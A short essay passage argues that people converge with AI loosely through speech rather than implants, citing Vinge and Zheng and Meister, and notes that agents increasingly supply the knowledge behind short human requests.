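People can also converge with machines more loosely, without surgery. Vinge counted very close use of ordinary computers as a way to amplify intelligence, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI systems every week. If Zheng and Meister are right, speech already carries about as much information as a healthy person can express, so an implant would add little. A short request can still set off days of work by AI agents, because the agents supply most of the knowledge needed to carry it out. The person's share of the thinking shrinks as the agents improve, whether the request is spoken or sent through an implant.
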